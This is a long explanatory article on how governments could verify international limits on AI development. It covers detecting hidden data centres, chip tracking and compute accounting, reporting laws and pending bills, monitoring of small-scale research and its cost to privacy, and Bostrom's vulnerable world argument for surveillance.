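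Overhead images have also exposed a breach of local rules. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, according to FAS. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 turbines. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Cooling equipment gives a rough idea of a site's power use. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large data centres, counts the cooling units and measures their fans. It estimated that the Colossus data centre used 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. The method can be wrong by a factor of two because satellite images don't show how fast the fans are turning. They also don't show which chips are inside or what they are used for.

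In all these cases the analysts already knew where to look. FAS considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres without prior leads, because the buildings can look too ordinary and smaller data centres may occupy part of an existing building. Epoch AI estimated that, as of November 2025, about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered was at sites too obscure to appear in any news report, rumour or database. The owners weren't necessarily hiding these sites, so a determined state could presumably conceal a larger share.

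Heat may be a better clue. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising because AI chips give off so much heat. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes thermal images with pixels 3.5 metres across, fine enough to pick out parts of a large building. FAS leaves the question of how well this works for data centres to future research. Many factories are hot too, so a thermal image could at most produce a list of buildings to check by other means. An image of a whole district would also include its homes.

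### Data centres under the sea

A data centre on the seabed would have no roof to photograph, and seawater would cool it. In September 2026, Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a leading model in one, using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. They concluded that it was possible but unlikely.

The main difficulty with running an undersea AI data centre is repairs, rather than power or cooling. Submarine cables already carry far more than 150 megawatts. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 per cent failed, but nobody could fix those until the capsule came up. Ordinary computing can tolerate this, but a training run, with its thousands of optical connections, needs constant attention. Microsoft's capsule was also far smaller than an AI data centre would be, drawing only 240 kilowatts, and the company ended the project in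 2024.

An undersea data centre would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. Few shipyards can build large pressure vessels, and only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables. Commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can see ships at night and through cloud. Watching shipyards and cable ships would also intrude very little on private life. The running site itself would be much harder to detect. In most coastal waters, currents would spread its heat too thinly to measure from space. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar noise.

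### Power, customs and bank records

A utility has to plan for a 100-megawatt customer long before connecting it, so it will usually know about a large data centre before satellite analysts do. A government could ask utilities to name only the customers that use more than, say, 10 megawatts, which would exclude every household. By contrast, police searching for cannabis growers have to compare the electricity bills of ordinary homes.

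Power records indicate how much computing a site could be doing, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Abroad, a government would need spies or its own measuring devices to get data on power use. Wasil and colleagues think that such rough measurements might reveal only large violations. Power records are also incomplete because some operators generate their own power. For example, xAI put gas turbines for a second Memphis site across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI followed their progress through satellite images and public statements.

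Customs officers can look for a sudden rise in imports of AI chips that a country's known data centres don't explain. The United States already makes similar checks on arms exports through its Blue Lantern programme, in which officials ask who the buyer is and how the goods are used, both before and after shipment. But customs records depend on honest paperwork, and they don't cover chips that a country makes itself.

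Banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as they now report suspected money laundering. One bank report in the early 2010s led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. A $3 billion chip order is easy to notice, although most orders of that size come from well-known cloud companies with an obvious reason to place them. The reports would be most useful against private groups, because a state can pay through its own institutions, and its banks are unlikely to report it to a foreign government.

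### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should mainly track AI chips. Their strongest reason is that training one model can be split across several data centres. A run that needs 100,000 H100s might use 20 sites of 5,000 chips, each drawing about 6 megawatts, too little to stand out. When they wrote in 2024, companies had already trained leading models across more than one site, and the method was improving. Scher and Thiergart expected it to cost more than using a single site, but not enough more to deter a state.

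Another objection to regulating buildings is that many data centres have nothing to do with AI. AI accounted for less than 20 per cent of data centres' power use in 2024, so inspectors would have spent most of their time at unrelated sites, some of them running secret government networks. AI's share has probably grown since, but the objection still applies. Chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories, so a government could start a record for each chip before it reaches a customer.

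A chip registry lists who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors can check the list by visiting a data centre, counting the chips and leaving cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could do this now if the owners or the owners' governments let inspectors in.

A location check does part of the same job from a distance. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

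maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × (reply time in milliseconds) / 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away from it. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Replies to several servers narrow the area, usually enough to identify the country but not the street, which helps protect the owner's privacy. The weak point is the key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracts it can make another device answer in the chip's place.

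The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia, one of its members, seems to have been more confident in private. Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a reporter's question about it.

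Tracking features could also make chips less secure. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it in 1994. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper chip exposed the content of conversations, while a location check need not reveal anything about the chip's work. Still, attackers can target any feature that answers messages from outside, and a flaw would affect every chip with that feature.

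Chip tracking misses most chips already sold, and it fails if a country can make advanced chips in secret. It would also become much more intrusive if people learned to train dangerous models on pooled gaming computers, because a registry would then have to include graphics cards in private homes. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies or whistleblowers would probably notice an attempt to pool so many machines, and they recognise that monitoring consumer hardware would raise serious privacy problems.

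They recommend watching both chips and construction sites. For domestic regulation, where companies mostly obey the law, they think watching data centres may be enough.

### Checking what known chips are doing

A secret training run could also take place inside a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart describe a check called compute accounting. The operator declares what each chip did and for how long, and inspectors re-run a sample of the work to see whether they get the same result. The operator must then show that the unexplained hours are too few for a banned training run.

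Compute accounting has to cover nearly every large site, because small gaps at many sites can add up to a full training run. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours a month. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of them, the other 720,000 a month would take eight years to add up to a full run. But 100 such sites with the same gap would have enough unexplained time for a new run every month. Re-running a company's work may also expose its secrets in a way that counting its chips does not.

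Because each method has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using six of them together. The system would cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that it leaves smaller users alone.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Most detailed view of what the chips do | Unsolved security problems, and some chips may need replacing |
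| Devices that read data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | Hard to build and install, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
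| Interviews with staff | Simple, with many precedents | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | One country can act alone | More hostile, and hard for others to check |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, and the chance of detection depends heavily on that. If each of six independent layers had an even chance of catching a violation, only one violation in 64 would escape. If the three that rely on people all failed, as they might in a state whose citizens are afraid to talk, one in eight would escape.

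The technical layers are also the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until engineers do much more work. These layers monitor chips that inspectors can reach or that already contain the right features, so they are of limited use for finding an unknown building full of older chips. To find one, a government would still depend mostly on spies, insiders and evidence of chip purchases. Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme.

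Money can persuade insiders to report a hidden data centre. Wasil and colleagues cite the US programme for financial whistleblowers, which awarded $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch. Such awards come out of the penalties, so a programme aimed at a foreign government would need another source of funds. A state might stop its employees from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person.

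### What companies must report in late 2026

Current laws contain only parts of such a system, and most concern a model's safety rather than where it was trained.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The model's existence, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached; serious incidents |
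| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Location, size and energy use, every year |
| US export controls | Companies sending advanced chips abroad | Licence applications for restricted destinations; sales records, kept for five years |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days; the largest developers also summarise the risks of models they use internally |
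| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the EU threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about a month. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act covers models that companies offer in the EU. It exempts military and national security uses, and most research done before a model's release. A developer who trained a model in secret and never released it could fall outside the act.

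The energy directive comes closest to a register of sites, though it was not written with AI in mind. Its threshold is 500 kilowatts, enough to power about 400 H100s, which is far fewer than a leading cluster has. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

The United States briefly had a similar federal rule. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the location of any cluster with a top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, about that of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had also proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but had not adopted the rule when Biden left office.

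A reporting law gives officials a list of declared sites, so they can concentrate on large power users and chip buyers who are not on it. The law won't reveal a developer who ignores it. But it makes failing to declare a site an offence in itself, as it is for nuclear material, so inspectors don't have to prove what the chips were doing.

### Proposals before Congress and from the AI companies

The Chip Security Act, the proposal closest to becoming law, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. The version introduced in the US Congress in 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. Later drafts are looser. Newsroom America lists three ways to comply: inspections, a statement by the company, or signals from the chip itself. The company's statement is the weakest of these because a smuggler could lie in it.

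Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found other gaps in the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training, but the passages quoted in the article support most of the criticism. The deadline has grown from 180 days to a year, and stronger measures might not be compulsory for about four years. The inspections are "periodic" and need not be unannounced. The Commerce Department may record the location and user of every exported chip but doesn't have to, even though that record would be the most useful tool for later verification. The main requirement applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not create a register of American owners.

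Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that in early December the last senior lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The text came out on 8 December, and the House had not yet voted on it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill newly requires businesses to track their chips. A former White House official told them that it would also require licences for remote access to AI chips. This would extend the rules to cloud companies, which can rent out a chip's computing power without the chip crossing a border.

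People in the AI industry have asked for broader controls. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law that would put evaluators inside the leading laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

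Sacks is right that large companies can afford evaluators more easily than their smaller competitors can. But the plan is a narrow form of monitoring, because it covers only a few companies that already know they are under scrutiny. Evaluators with access to a company's computing schedules could notice an undisclosed training run, but they could not find a laboratory that nobody had told them about.

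## Could small-scale AI research be monitored, and at what cost to researchers?

Even a tiny secret AI laboratory can matter, because a better training method reduces the number of chips that everyone else needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that eight H100s were enough to develop about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the original papers to work out how much computing power it took to develop each of 36 improvements in training methods.

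One of the 36 was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google developed it on a single machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the transformer's main calculations, took the equivalent of about two and a half H100s, and a method for spreading a model's training across many chips took about 50.

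These figures probably understate the work involved. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at a larger scale. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a secret team would need more chips to learn which of its ideas were good. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise now, but would have more reason under a ban.

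The hardware researchers use for this work has also roughly doubled in speed each year. If that continues, the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cluster of that size draws about 1.3 megawatts, so it would be easier to find than eight chips. But the trend is based on researchers who could get more chips every year, and it may not hold for people who can't.

### Eight chips on an electricity bill

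At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, the usual figure for a large data centre, eight H100s running for a 730-hour month use:

8 × 1.3 kilowatts × 730 hours = 7,592 kilowatt-hours

That is a little above the threshold of 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month at which, according to the digital rights group EFF, Sacramento's utility reported homes to the police in 2014. By 2023 the utility had cut the threshold to 2,800, which three H100s would just exceed. The utility's own analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain such bills.

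Searching for small clusters by power use would therefore mean going through household bills, and most of the homes flagged would contain nothing unusual. The search will get harder as chips improve. If chips keep doing 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, the equivalent of eight H100s will need only about 3,000 kilowatt-hours a month in two years. Even the power that eight H100s use today would look ordinary in an office.

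The chips might not have to run all month either. About half of the innovations Barnett studied took no more total computation than training GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Scher puts that at around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed can do in under four days, using about 900 kilowatt-hours.

Even a perfect search would find only chips, which might be legal to own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites and train models with fewer than 10²² operations without asking permission. But it would ban research into better training methods at any scale, so inspectors would have to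 find out what even the owner of eight chips was working on.

### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

Scher's 2026 paper starts from that draft treaty and asks how governments could check that nobody is doing banned research. It leaves open which research to ban. Its 28 measures fall into four groups:

| Group | Measures | Examples | Whom they mainly affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | AI specialists, officials and people under suspicion |
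| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, employee-monitoring software, pre-publication review | Staff of AI companies, some other researchers and chip makers |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, scanning of AI queries, lists of approved models | AI developers and users of AI services |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of AI systems that can do AI research | AI developers and people who would use those systems |

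Scher models the rewards for whistleblowers on a US financial programme that has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Under the draft treaty, governments would also offer asylum to informants and their families, and companies could not enforce secrecy agreements against them. Informants mostly report on a project they already know about, so the scheme intrudes little on anyone else unless a report is mistaken or malicious.

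Interviews affect more people because inspectors choose people for their expertise and need no evidence against them. The draft treaty covers former researchers on restricted topics and current researchers in neighbouring fields. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, perhaps with the researcher's own government watching, and the authorities could also track where these people work. A scientist who left an AI company for an unrelated job might still have to explain the move.

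Scher's list also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher suggests that even weak signals could prompt further investigation. That seems a poor use of lie detectors, because most of the people tested would be innocent and some of them would fail anyway.

Search warrants require evidence first, so they affect far fewer people, but they can expose almost everything about each person. Researchers keep notes, code and records of experiments, so a search would probably find any banned work. Their computers also hold private messages and unpublished lawful research. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrants. This would guard against a government that protects its own researchers and against foreign inspectors who go too far.

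Employee-monitoring software records what people do on their work devices. Many companies already use it to prevent leaks, but they don't normally let outside inspectors oversee it. Depending on its settings, the software could capture a complaint about a manager as easily as a banned experiment. Scher suggests moving staff into secure rooms without personal devices if inspectors fear that the software is being evaded. These measures would apply to everyone in a high-risk organisation, including people whose work has nothing to do with the ban.

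Pre-publication review reveals less about researchers' daily lives, since the authorities see only finished results. But it also affects everyone who would have read the work. Computer scientists often share code publicly while still writing it, and in high-risk fields they would have to stop sharing it this early. If a reviewer wrongly blocks a paper, other scientists may never know it existed, so nobody outside the process can easily correct the mistake.

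Scanning AI queries would affect by far the most people. Software would examine users' queries, the AI system's answers and its tool use, then flag anything that looks like banned research. AI companies already scan for some prohibited uses, such as attempts to make biological weapons. Extending this to AI research would be technically simple, but proving to foreign inspectors that it covered everything would be hard. An AI system needs few chips to answer queries, so scanning would give high confidence only if nearly every cluster ran the software. Users could also disguise their queries.

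This is bulk monitoring even if software does all the reading and passes only a few cases to a person. Scher favours automated checks partly because engineers could design them to protect privacy, though several of the techniques still need substantial research.

### Where the ban would end

Besides deliberate repression and excessive surveillance, Scher warns that even well-meaning officials could harm lawful research by applying the rules badly.

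Mistakes of that kind seem likely, because the boundary is hard to draw. The draft treaty would restrict work that "significantly" improves general-purpose AI, while allowing work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. But a method that hospital researchers develop for reading scans may also improve a general system. The treaty would forbid people to do, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. An international office could change the categories as the technology developed, so a university lecturer might have to check each year whether a course was still legal.

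Scher informally estimates that making the research a crime would reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If so, the law would achieve most of its purpose without anyone searching homes or reading queries. Fear of punishment would presumably also drive people away from lawful work that is close to what the law bans. This is a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful acts because they think someone is watching them.

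### Secret from the moment someone thinks of it

The United States has restricted a whole field of knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out without access to government files. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A 1951 law lets the government order inventors not to disclose what is in their patent applications, and officials have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. Scher and colleagues cite both laws as precedents for restricting AI research.

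The best-known test of the born-secret rule came in March 1979, when the government asked a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, said all his information was public. The government replied that he had combined ideas that nobody had published together before.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government and blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, writing that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, which a later court could put right, while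 wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

The ban lasted only months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator pointing out where the secret had already been published. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers published it. After another newspaper printed a private citizen's account of the secret, the government gave up, and the magazine ran the article in November. The judge's answer to the magazine's earlier request to lift the ban was secret, and the defendants couldn't read it.

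Warren's comparison would be risky to apply to AI research. It gives much more weight to how bad the worst outcome would be than to how likely it is, so a court could use it to suppress almost any paper that someone connects with human extinction. Warren was ruling on a particular article about an existing weapon, and he had a sworn statement from the physicist Hans Bethe that the article described the weapon's essential design. It would be hard to show that most papers on AI training pose such a direct danger.

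A country that learned the secret of the hydrogen bomb still needed a large industry to build one, which gave other governments time and something to look for. An AI training method that works on a few chips would give them neither, so the case for keeping it secret is stronger. But if developing the method also took only a few chips, another team could soon discover it independently.

### Is computer code speech?

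Much AI research consists of code, so the US government's power to limit its publication would depend partly on whether code counts as speech under the First Amendment. The leading dispute began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed an export licence to publish it. At first, the department said the same about his academic paper.

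In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse an export licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. Once an application reached the president there was no deadline, and no court could review the decision. The judges also saw evidence that some cryptographers were already censoring themselves in case their statements affected later applications.

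The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling later that year to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, but its reasoning remains influential. In 2000, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

A newer case concerns a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. In February 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment covers some code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use for expression. The publisher of the files lost because it had not given the court enough facts to tell which kind they were. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls the ruling's five-factor test for future cases a significant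 addition to the law.

Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness to qualify for First Amendment protection. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, but it does not yet show whether the court will take the case.

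A paper about a training method would almost certainly count as speech, and readable training code probably would too. It is less clear whether the numbers that make up a trained model would, because people can't read them as they read source code. Running an experiment is also easier to regulate than describing one. If the American government wanted to review AI papers before publication, it would probably need precise criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. Precise criteria would be difficult to write under the draft treaty because its categories can change.

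These protections would apply only in the United States. A worldwide treaty would also require governments with weaker courts to monitor their researchers, and some of those governments would welcome a pretext for surveillance.

### Are there few enough researchers to watch?

Supporters of research limits can reply that very few scientists would notice them. Scher and colleagues give rough numbers for several groups:

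| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is partly a guess. Six companies name 2,708 contributors in total in papers and announcements about their models, and Scher and colleagues allowed for other companies that don't publish such lists.

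If only the first two groups mattered, monitoring could be as narrow as a pathogen register. The history of the transformer partly supports this reply. Its inventors needed little hardware, but they were experts at a well-known company, so a register of leading researchers would have included them. Similarly, Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for its own model, although companies tend to cite their own work.

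But the draft treaty also covers people in neighbouring fields, whose number is much closer to the 70,000 conference-goers than to the 5,000 company staff. Most of them would be doing lawful work. An intelligence agency may be able to follow tens of thousands of people, but that is a lot of people to interview and monitor at work.

The reply also depends on people doing the research, and AI systems are doing a growing share of it. Scher expects them to do a substantial part, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project now needs experts as well as chips, but once AI systems can do the experts' work, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable system. A list of leading scientists would then leave out many possible violators.

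Scher sees an advantage in this change because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than closely monitoring people. That is reasonable when a system works by itself inside a company's data centre, where inspectors could read its code and experiment logs without learning about anyone's private life. But many AI systems work for individual users, and their logs contain those users' questions and documents. Governments might interview fewer scientists but scan the queries of many more people.

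Governments could avoid some of that scanning by preventing companies from building systems that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and cap the model's score on tests of research ability. Users would keep their privacy, but programmers would lose some of their most useful tools. Evaluators also can't yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a system that passed the tests might still be able to do the research. And the rule would not affect capable models that people had already copied, so governments would still have to look for the chips running them.

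## What justifies watching people who have done nothing wrong?

Most people whose purchases, power bills or research an agency examines are innocent, so suspicion can't be the reason for examining them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers the most ambitious alternative, arguing that civilisation might survive some future inventions only if states could watch everyone. Governments usually rely on narrower grounds, such as the consent of those they inspect.

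### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nobody can un-invent a technology, so a drawn ball never goes back in the urn. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

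The atomic bomb shows what Bostrom means by luck. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, where a bomb can be made with glass and a battery, secrecy would soon fail. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining the danger, which would spread the idea. If the government closed physics departments, the physicists who lost their jobs would try to guess why, and some would succeed.

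The next premise is that the world is now in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking laws, even laws that more than 99 per cent of people strongly support. No global institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them.

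The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (more than 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

A technology can be a black ball even if it is harder to make than the glass-and-battery bomb. The more damage one incident can do, the fewer people need to be capable of causing it to put civilisation at risk. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if it were a small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably end within a few years if it were a disease that could kill billions from a single release.

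Bostrom considers four solutions. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster. Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly everyone, since one exception might be enough to cause a catastrophe. That leaves very effective preventive policing, to stop individuals, and strong global governance, to restrain states and make each of them police its own territory. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country, even one protecting a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

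Watching private citizens would do little to prevent a war if a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever state struck first. It might even make a war worse by helping states keep firm control over their own people, which the bloodiest wars have depended on.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon", with deliberately Orwellian names for its parts, to show what very effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the sound and pictures as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until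 an investigation needs them.

Bostrom supposes that the system's cost might fall to about $140 per person a year. For today's population that would be over $1.1 trillion a year, which he puts at less than 1 per cent of world output. He gives $140 as an example of an affordable price and does not calculate what the system would cost to build. He thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, but only if it worked as intended.

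He does not say that anyone should build it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason to favour stronger policing, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He does not judge whether other considerations outweigh it. He told Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*).

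The paper also lists what could go wrong. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. People who thought everything they did was recorded might become cautious and conventional. A world government could fall to a harmful ideology and then prevent anyone from trying an alternative.

Readers still had some reason to take the paper as a case for surveillance. It has many pages on why the world might need such a system and only a few paragraphs on the dangers, which Bostrom says are already well known.

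### Objections to the argument

Very few people want to kill millions of others. Governments can often deter or bargain with people who threaten destruction to get something. Critics of the argument for monitoring expect people who want destruction for its own sake to be rarer and less capable. Aum Shinrikyo had money and science graduates, but its attempts to spread anthrax failed.

Bostrom replies that even a tiny fraction of humanity is a lot of people. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the penalty, or over 8,000 people worldwide. That figure is a guess, but he also argues that reducing it would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many willing people a disaster would require. Suppose the number is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on, across six tenfold steps. Halving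 the number of willing people lowers it by only 0.3 of a step, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, so it would prevent disaster in about 0.3 / 6, or 5 per cent, of cases. If the range covered three steps instead of six, halving would prevent disaster in about 10 per cent of cases.

Surveillance might also create more people who want destruction. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance becomes oppressive, oppression radicalises people, and the world becomes more vulnerable. The novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković calls for more research. If Bostrom's arithmetic is right, even doubling the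 number of such people would cause disaster in only another 5 to 10 per cent of cases. Radicalisation therefore seems a smaller worry than the oppression itself.

A further objection is that governments have less intrusive ways to prevent a catastrophe. They can restrict materials, and scientists can develop vaccines and protective equipment that make a weapon less deadly. Bostrom agrees that such measures work against many technologies. He wants research to favour protective technologies over dangerous ones, and he supports background checks for staff in some laboratories. He adds that existing checks focus on samples of dangerous organisms, although information and equipment increasingly matter more.

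Bostrom's case for surveillance rests on the technologies that these measures would not stop. Nobody can restrict inputs as common as glass and batteries. A vaccine has to reach most people in time, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once. This is a good reply, but it applies only to a technology that defeats every ordinary defence, and he does not claim to have found one. A nuclear bomb still needs rare material, and many laboratories buy DNA from commercial suppliers who can check the order.

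Ćirković proposes that researchers map how technologies depend on one another, so that they can find the dangerous ones in advance and leave them alone. But predicting inventions is hard, and a good map could help the wrong people. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-seeking people to start what became the leading AI companies.

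The danger of tyranny is harder to answer. A government that could stop anyone from building a weapon could also stop anyone from organising an opposition. Critics point out that states have killed and starved enormous numbers of their own people, and that a world government would have no outside rival to restrain it. It might also want the most dangerous weapons for itself, to stay in control.

Bostrom accepts that even an unused system would carry the risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests building the system in advance but using little of it until a threat appears. Several independent bodies would have to agree before it could operate, and each official would see only the information they needed. He also thinks a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis.

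Nielsen asks whether it is possible to design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. He has no design yet, but is somewhat encouraged by existing organisations. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet he thinks Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency have done surprisingly little harm to individuals.

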